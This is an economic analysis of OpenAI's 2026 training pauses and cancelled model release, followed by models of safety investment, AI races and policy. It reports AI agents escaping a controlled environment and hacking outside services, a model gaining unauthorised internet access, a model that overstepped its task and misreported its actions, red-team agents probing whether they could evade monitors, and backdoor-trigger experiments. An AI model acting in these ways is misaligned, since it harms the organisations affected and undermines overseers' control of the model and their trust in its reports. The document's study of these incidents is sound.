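In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, and it cancelled the release of a model it had already built. These decisions reduced output in the short run. They may also show that the company had spent too little on safety earlier, since it might have avoided them with better-protected research systems and a better-behaved model. OpenAI described large costs in its statements but did not put a dollar figure on them.

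### What stopped and what continued

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It paused training again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

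| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Other research and work on products |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Training and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security tests of the research systems |
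| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Access to the earlier GPT-6 Astra |

The two pauses in training add up to 25 days, but some projects were delayed for longer because OpenAI checked each one separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that a significant number of projects involving its new model, Astra, were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The laboratory as a whole lost less than 25 days, however, because much of its other work continued.

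A pause also delays later models by less than its full length if the laboratory is adding machines. In Gan's model, a laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year, but research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so research becomes twice as fast. A complete halt of 11 days, a year before the finish, would therefore delay the finish by only about five and a half days. The delay could be longer if researchers needed the results of a paused run to plan the next one.

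How much OpenAI lost in computing power depends on what the machines did during the pause. If they stood idle, OpenAI lost all the work they could have done. If they ran safety tests or served customers, it lost only the difference in value between that work and the paused training. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it increased the computing power for studying how its models reason and act. Some computing power therefore moved from capability research to safety, but the company has not disclosed how much, or how many machines stood idle.

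Staff time is just as hard to price. The engineers who rebuilt OpenAI's research systems would have been paid anyway, so the company lost whatever else they would have built. It also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of real organisations during evaluations. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations reduced its safety work, because a company uses such tests to learn what its models can do. The effect on Anthropic's release dates is unclear.

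### What OpenAI gained from the September pause

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reports that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

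The tests also helped people outside the company. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Part of the return on the pause is therefore avoided losses for users who may never have bought anything from OpenAI.

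It is harder to say how long the improvements will last. A stronger barrier between research systems and the internet can protect many later training runs, but a more capable model may get through it. OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent the September incident. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had corrected all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the corrections.

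### Monitoring as a running cost

The new monitoring may reduce OpenAI's training more than the two pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If a laboratory has a fixed number of machines and has to monitor everything they do, it can do only 100/120, or 83 percent, as much work as before. Over a year, the 17 percent loss equals 61 days of work.

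The actual loss is probably smaller, because the 20 percent applies only to inference, when the model attempts its tasks. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power to adjust the model afterwards. If inference takes half the computing power, monitoring adds 10 percent to the whole training run and the loss is equivalent to 33 days a year. OpenAI was also monitoring some of its training before July, so not all of this loss is new.

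The cost may fall as the methods improve, as it did for Anthropic's safety classifiers. But OpenAI's system already uses cheap checks on everything and expensive ones only on suspicious cases, so it may have less room for savings. Its monitoring is also harder than the classifiers' task, because it involves tracking long series of actions and detecting signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

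False alarms also reduce output by interrupting training and customers' work. OpenAI's staff are expected to pause a training run if they can't rule out a serious alert about it within 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops. OpenAI's statements don't give the number of false alarms, so how much work customers lose this way is unknown.

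### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, with less human help than earlier models needed. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model in October as planned. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report its actions accurately. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

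The new model was also better at persisting when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful but can also make it more dangerous. In July, OpenAI described a different model that devised a new training technique in an internal test, but also looked for ways to act outside the limits of its environment where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, similarly said of GPT-6.1 Astra that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

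By September, OpenAI had spent the money to train GPT-6.1 Astra and could not recover it by releasing the model. The loss from the cancellation is the extra income the new model would have brought. If OpenAI earns 100 units a month with GPT-6 Astra and would have earned 105 with its successor, each month of delay costs it 5 units, less whatever it would have spent on running and supporting the new model. Nobody outside the company can replace these invented figures with real ones, because OpenAI has not published a sales forecast for the model.

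Customers may have lost less from the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra than its abilities suggest. For example, an older agent might finish 70 of 100 tasks and correctly report that it failed at the other 30, while a newer one finishes 80, correctly reports failing at 10 and falsely reports finishing the last 10. The newer agent is worth more to its users only if a false report does less damage than a finished task does good. The damage could be far greater if the agent falsely reports making a backup. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra gave false reports, so it isn't possible to tell whether releasing it would have increased usable output.

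OpenAI may be able to recover part of its investment by training the model further or using the same base model for a successor. In that case, the return on much of the spending would be delayed rather than lost. The company gave no new release date in September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that the new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

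### If caution reduced output

On one reading of these events, OpenAI gave up some output from useful models and training runs to lower the risk of harm, moving along its production frontier towards more safety. Measuring the cost would require knowing what would have happened if the company had carried on.

Without the pauses, OpenAI might have had another breach, and a serious one could have stopped training for much longer than 25 days, so the pauses may have increased output over the whole year. If nothing more would have gone wrong, they cost OpenAI the full value of the lost work. The September breach makes the first possibility more plausible because it shows that the danger had not passed. But OpenAI contained that breach, so it doesn't show how much damage another would have done.

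The cost to the economy also depends on OpenAI's rivals. If customers switched to equally good models from other companies, OpenAI would lose revenue but total output would hardly change. More output would be lost if those companies slowed down too, because customers would have no comparable model to switch to. In February, Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause training, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, but by September its chief executive and OpenAI's were both calling for slower development.

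### If earlier spending was too low

The other reading is that OpenAI lost output because it had neglected safety before the summer. This requires a different counterfactual, in which the company spends more on safety earlier and avoids the breaches or corrects the model's behaviour in time.

The July breach is the best evidence for this view. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already on its products would have prevented the breach. It also acknowledges that it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The company therefore seems to have had a suitable method but not applied it widely enough, which would mean it was operating inside its frontier.

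Wider use of the safeguards would still have slowed training. If monitoring reduces training by 17 percent and would have prevented the two-week pause in August, OpenAI would have saved training time only by introducing it less than 12 weeks before the pause. With a 9 percent reduction, the limit is 22 weeks. This calculation leaves out the engineering work after the breach and the harm to Hugging Face, which both strengthen the case for acting earlier.

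The evidence from the September pause is mixed. OpenAI's agents found the mistakes in its own services in less than two weeks, so the company could have found them sooner if it had looked. But it used its strongest models for that search, and the previous year's weaker models might have missed the less obvious flaws.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker example of underinvestment. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had benefited from several long-running alignment projects. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The work behind that improvement did not stop GPT-6.1 Astra from getting worse in other ways. Perhaps OpenAI needed to spend more on the new model, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to make an agent so persistent without making it harder to control.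 If nobody knows how, a larger budget would have helped only by paying for research that produced a new method.

One cancelled release would not prove that the company had spent too little on safety, even if more spending could have prevented it. In an invented example, a model is worth 100 units if the company releases it on time and 60 if it has to hold it back. Extra safety work costs 3 units.

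| | Chance that the company holds the model back | Average value after paying for extra safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Usual safety spending | 30% | 88 |
| Extra spending that works well | 15% | 91 |
| Extra spending that works poorly | 25% | 87 |

In this case, the company should spend more only if the extra work lowers the chance of holding the model back by more than 7.5 percentage points. Even if it makes the best choice, it will still have to hold back some models. An outsider who sees it hold one back can't tell whether it spent too little or was unlucky.

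Both readings can be correct because they concern decisions at different times. In September, OpenAI had a model with known faults and could release it or wait. Waiting reduced output then, whatever the company should have done in the spring.

### Why OpenAI's own account cannot settle the question

OpenAI knows its own schedules, but it can't observe what would have happened without the pauses. They may have prevented breaches, and its training plans might have slipped anyway for other reasons. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see these events, because describing a pause as expensive makes a company look responsible, and admitting that it neglected cheap precautions invites blame and possibly lawsuits.

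OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. Both findings may be right, because the tests were different, so any judgment of whether the earlier alignment work succeeded depends partly on who chose the test.

Outsiders could learn more from records that OpenAI made before the breaches, such as its training schedules and planned release dates. They could use logs of machine activity during the pauses to measure how much computing power stood idle. Research projects resumed gradually in August, so outsiders could also compare teams that resumed early with similar teams that had to wait. The two groups would differ because OpenAI gave priority to safety research, but comparing only capability projects might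 give a reasonable estimate of how much progress was lost in each week of waiting.

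## Whether those who pay for safety receive the return

Safety spending can raise total output and still lose money for the company that pays. OpenAI paid for the search that found the flaw in Brotli, for example, but much of the benefit went to other users of that software.

Suppose a piece of safety work costs *C* and adds *R* to the whole economy, in usable output and avoided losses. The company that pays receives a share *s* of *R*, wins extra profit *G* from its rivals, and loses profit *L* to them because the work slows it down. The economy gains if *R* is greater than *C*, but the company gains only if

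*sR* + *G* − *L* > *C*.

If safety work costs 60 and adds 100, and the company receives half of that, it loses 10 while the economy gains 40. Winning 20 from its rivals would turn its loss into a profit of 10. A company can also profit from wasteful work. If the work adds only 40, and the company again receives half but also wins 50 from its rivals, it gains 10 while the economy loses 20.

### One provider and many competing firms

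*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms may spend too much on safety and the provider too little. If a travel agency uses the model as a chatbot and it gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider bears no direct cost.

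A firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data behind its version of the model. The cost with perfect training is *a*, and *b* determines how much errors add. A higher β means that extra data removes errors faster. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of errors.

The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm. It then bargains with each firm separately over a fee, and each firm decides how much safety data to add for its own use. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce.

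The following example uses invented numbers in Tsoy's formulas. Ten travel agencies sell fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), β is 1, and each effective unit of data costs an agency 1. The market is large enough that errors reduce the profit of an agency with *n* units by 10,000/*n* if its rivals' costs stay the same. The agency therefore minimises 10,000/*n* + *n* by choosing 100 units.

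An agency that makes fewer errors gains mostly by taking customers from the others. When all ten improve together, errors cost each agency only 2,500/*n*, so they would earn the most by agreeing on 50 units each. Including customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services raises the figure to 9,375/*n* and the best choice to about 97 units each.

| Safety data per agency | Cost of errors and data to each agency | Cost to each agency and its customers |
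|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 237.5 |
| 100 | 125 | 193.8 |

Competition costs each agency 25 in profit, but its customers gain almost 69. The agencies would be better off if they had agreed to invest less, but the economy would be worse off.

More competitors do not always lead to more safety work, however. Each additional firm also reduces the others' sales, which lowers their profit from having fewer errors. In Tsoy's model, each firm's target for safety data therefore falls as the number of firms rises.

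### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's general data is less useful to travel agencies than their own data. Suppose that *N* units of it add √*N* effective units to every agency's total, and that each unit costs the provider 1/16. Each agency wants 100 effective units in total, so every effective unit from the provider saves each of the ten agencies 1. If the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power and the subscription fee is fixed, the provider receives half of these savings.

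| Provider's data | Effective units for each agency | Provider's cost | Total savings for agencies | Provider's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 400 | 800 | 0 | 400 |

The provider stops at 1,600 units. Going on to 6,400 would cost it another 300 and save the agencies another 400, but its fees would rise by only 200. The agencies could profitably pay for the extra work together, but each one bargains alone after the provider has spent the money, so the provider cannot count on them to do so. If the provider charges by the amount of text processed, it does even less, because such fees discourage use of the model, and it supplies only 32.5 effective units.

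In this example, the extra work would replace ten separate efforts with one shared effort that uses fewer resources. The chatbots would be no safer, since every agency would still have 100 effective units. The industry is therefore inside its production frontier, because it could have the same safety with resources left over.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, so its results apply only to ordinary errors. The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful. The constant *a* already includes any usefulness a firm gives up for safety, and extra data only brings training closer to the best balance. That assumption can fail in practice, as the experiments in which narrow refusal training halved reasoning scores show. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, so the best amount of safety data for society could be higher than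 97 units.

### Cheaper computing and the cost of staying safe

Competition over speed can make safety spending less profitable, because a company that moves computing power to safety may fall behind. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of work by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu, describes competing developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. Cheaper computing lets them buy more of both, but stronger models may also be harder to keep safe.

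If the developers are identical, cheaper computing raises safety only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance. Suppose cheaper computing lets every developer double both its performance and its safety work. The developers become safer if a model that is twice as strong needs only 1.5 times as much safety work to keep risk the same, but more dangerous if it needs three times as much.

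Safety tends to be higher when one developer is far ahead, because the leader risks little by spending less on performance. A small lead can be worse for safety than none, since the developers behind may give up safety to catch up. A modest subsidy can therefore reduce safety if it brings a lagging developer closer to the leader. Even a subsidy to a careful developer may push its competitors to take more risks. Jensen and colleagues think it is probably better to give discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit.

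An experiment gives some support to the claim about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' moves in earlier rounds. Such a game can show how people react to falling behind, but a real developer also has to consider lawsuits, its staff and its customers.

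### Racing towards something that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

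When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Suppose, for example, that the winner gains 100 if all goes well and that a catastrophe costs every firm 150. With few firms and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 50 on average. With many firms and a 50 percent risk, winning is worth −25, so a firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if another firm will build it anyway, losing the race is worth −75, so the firm still prefers to win.

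Jones described the same reasoning to Gilson, in which each laboratory believes that slowing down would not change the outcome and that it may be more careful than its rivals. In the example, a firm that spends more on safety reduces the danger for everyone but risks falling from −25 to −75. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI but can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above the critical level.

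### When rivals restrain themselves

Shared danger can also make companies cautious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed of development. While the stronger company's model is above the threshold, both companies risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

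Suppose both companies' models start at the threshold, and that their profits grow at a rate *x* when both race. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, and racing carries a constant hazard *h*. In years of current profit, each company's future is then worth

1/(*r* − *gx*) if both pace, and

1/(*r* − *x* + *h*) if both race.

Pacing is worth more than racing if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)*x*. With *r* = 15 percent, *x* = 10 percent and *g* = 0.5, this means a hazard above 5 percent a year. Pacing is then worth 10 years of profit, while racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 2 percent and 6.7 years at 10 percent.

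These companies consider only their own profits. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, racing is worth 11.1 years of profit, so they would accept a danger that others might find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also bore society's losses.

Two companies may race even when both would earn more by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the hazard is low and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels of hazard, either can persist, because one company's restraint does little good if its rival's model is just as dangerous. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can develop models internally for months before anyone notices, because one of them can build a large lead before its rival responds.

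### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid. A published safety method qualifies because any laboratory can use it without stopping others from doing the same.

Fudenberg and Koh treat the pace of safety progress as given, but their formula can be used to calculate the value of faster progress. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the value of pacing rises from 10 to 12.5 years of profit for each company. Suppose the necessary research costs 3 years of one company's profit. Together, the two companies would gain 5 years of profit before that cost. But a company that paid for the research alone would lose 0.5 while its rival gained 2.5, so each would rather wait for the other to pay.

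A company can receive more of the return on a safety method by keeping it secret or selling it. But if the company keeps it secret, other developers must repeat the work or do without the method. A company may still publish to recruit researchers, influence regulation, or help prevent accidents at other laboratories.

Some safety work pays for itself. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that directly cost them money, such as chatbots that serve customers badly and autonomous vehicles that crash. Kraprayoon expects too little private spending on understanding unexpected abilities, securing models against hostile states, and preventing failures that arise when many AI agents interact. Liability for these multi-agent failures is often unclear, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent them.

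The amount of private safety work also depends on how AI companies earn their money. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, some commercial strategies may create more demand for safety and security than others. A hospital, for instance, may pay extra for a dependable system, while users of a free entertainment app may not.

### Small public copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a leading model to publish a small "analog" model within three months, to produce more shared safety knowledge. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters as the original and would learn from the same data and from the original's answers. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog for use on the original. Upadhyay and colleagues claim that this would make more of both safety and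 innovation possible.

They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for initial training. That excludes staff time for the security tests and compliance reports that the proposal also requires. Even so, the cost is small compared with what Anthropic spent on computing for paying customers, which was up to $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. A discovery that reduced that spending by 0.004 percent would cover the estimated cost of one analog.

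Whether the frontier would shift depends on whether methods developed on small models work on much larger ones. In one experiment the proposal cites, researchers trained models to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger, then found a change to a small model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. When they adapted the change for larger models, the trigger's success rate in those models fell from about 100 percent to below 5 percent. In another experiment, changes developed on models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had the same effects on an 8-billion-parameter model as changes developed on that model itself.

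These results cover a much smaller difference in size than the proposal requires. Model sizes differed by a factor of at most six in the first experiment (0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters) and at most eight in the second, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original. The second group of researchers also found similar representations of words in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but this does not show that a safety method would work equally well across that range. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear in small models.

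Translating a change between models requires access to the internal workings of both. Outsiders would have only the small model, so the laboratory would have to do the translation and might have little reason to. Making the small model public could also help people find ways around the original's safeguards.

In a direct test, several outside teams would develop safety methods with an analog while similar teams worked without one. The laboratory would then apply both sets of methods to its large model and compare safety at the same usefulness and running cost. If the analog improved safety enough to justify its cost, the proposal would have shifted the frontier. The evidence so far makes that plausible but does not establish it.

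### What a public research programme would have to achieve

Governments could pay for shared safety knowledge directly. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) describes a break-even analysis in which the research organisation RAND examines whether a major national investment in making AI trustworthy could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

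A break-even analysis calculates how much good a programme would have to do to cover its cost, rather than predicting how much it will do. If a programme costs *C* and the harm it might prevent is *H*, it breaks even when it reduces the probability of that harm by *C*/*H*. The table applies this to a $10 billion programme. The losses are illustrative and are not RAND's estimates.

| Loss from an accident | Reduction in its probability needed to break even |
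|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

At $10 million per life, the programme would also break even if it saved 1,000 American lives on average, which would reduce each person's risk of death by about 3 in a million. Jones used the same value of life to argue for far larger budgets.

The programme could also pay for itself by making AI reliable enough to raise GDP, even if it prevented no accidents. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so a 0.01 percent increase would add $3 billion a year and recover the programme's cost in less than four years, ignoring discounting. A programme that both raised GDP and prevented accidents could recover its cost with a smaller effect on each.

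These requirements seem modest, but a programme might still fail to meet them. Research that produced no useful method would lose the whole $10 billion. The calculation should also count only the improvement over what companies would have achieved anyway.

### One accident and a whole industry

In his 2023 testimony to Congress, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, then RAND president Matheny argued that a major AI accident could destroy America's lead in the technology, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. He also argued that government involvement in safety standards and testing had helped the early aviation, car and drug industries win consumers' trust and lead their markets.

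If an accident at one AI company would harm the whole industry, each company's safety spending also protects its rivals. Suppose an accident would cost each of ten companies 100, and one company can lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points by spending 15. This would save the industry 20 on average, but the company that pays would save only 2 of that. It would need another reason to spend the money, such as the lawsuits it would face if it caused the accident.

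The history of nuclear power only partly supports Matheny's comparison. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades. But orders had collapsed before the accident, from about 40 in 1973 to about a dozen in total from 1975 to 1978. Electricity demand had grown more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates had risen. The accident made matters worse because regulators tightened the rules for plants still under construction.

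A nuclear accident in one country can lead others to close their plants, even though their utilities did not cause it. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last plants by 1990. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan and closed its last three in 2023, although an earlier government had already planned to abandon nuclear power. France, however, kept building reactors throughout the 1980s despite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

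AI companies may recover faster than the nuclear industry did. AI developers replace their models often, whereas a reactor takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so a change in the rules can ruin a project halfway through. But many businesses may depend on the same few models, which would let one fault spread quickly.

Some companies and countries could gain from being better prepared. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that what matters in the long run is AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately, gaining 10 a year and losing 4 to accidents. Another starts two years later and also gains 10 a year, but loses only 2. The second country's total net gain overtakes the first's eight years after the first country starts. Jackson's argument relies on hypothetical scenarios, and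 it would fail if the early leader gained a permanent advantage or learned to prevent accidents just as well.

### Who pays under each policy

In the travel agency example, three policies produce the same total gain but can divide it differently. A government could require the provider to use 6,400 units of safety data, pay half the cost of the provider's data, or supply all 6,400 units itself at the same cost. Under each policy, the provider, the agencies and taxpayers are 100 better off in total than when the provider chooses 1,600 units on its own.

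| Policy | Provider | Ten agencies | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirement for the provider | −100 | +200 | 0 | +100 |
| Subsidy for half the provider's costs | +100 | +200 | −200 | +100 |
| Public research, free to the provider | +300 | +200 | −400 | +100 |

Public research costs taxpayers the most because it replaces the provider's own work. Once the government supplies 1,600 units, the provider has no reason to pay for any, so taxpayers have to fund all 6,400. This crowding out isn't inevitable. ARI, an American policy group, argues that research funding by the National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. The risk of crowding out is smallest when governments fund research that companies would not otherwise do, such as the work on interacting agents that Kraprayoon recommends.

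Subsidies can also waste money on work that fails or that companies would have done anyway. Matheny recommends prizes, which pay only for results, so researchers bear the cost of failed attempts. Prizes suit problems for which a judge can recognise a solution. Jones suggested to Gilson that a tax on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, could fund safety research. AI companies and their customers would then pay for the research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the tax itself would make identical developers safer if the cost of safety rises quickly as AI models improve, but less safe if it doesn't.

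Liability makes companies pay for damage they cause. In Tsoy's model, fines that raised the agencies' cost of errors by 44 percent would lead each agency to increase its safety data from 100 to 120 units. The provider would not increase its safety work, because that work only replaces data the agencies would otherwise collect, and the cost of that data hasn't changed. Liability also deters the largest disasters only weakly, because a company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 1 percent of it.

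A minimum standard of 120 units for the agencies' chatbots would achieve the same safety without fines, but the agencies and their customers would together lose about 4.4 per agency, because the agencies already provided slightly more safety than was best for the market. The standard would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 4.4 per agency in harm that the model leaves out. Companies would pay for the standard at first but could recover some of the cost through higher prices. Tsoy warns that very strict rules could deter firms from using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

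A minimum safety standard applies to every company racing to develop AI, so none falls behind the others by meeting it. A company that would lose money by taking the same measures alone may therefore support requiring them of everyone. But the standard protects companies in this way only if it also applies to their foreign competitors and if regulators can detect violations inside the laboratories.
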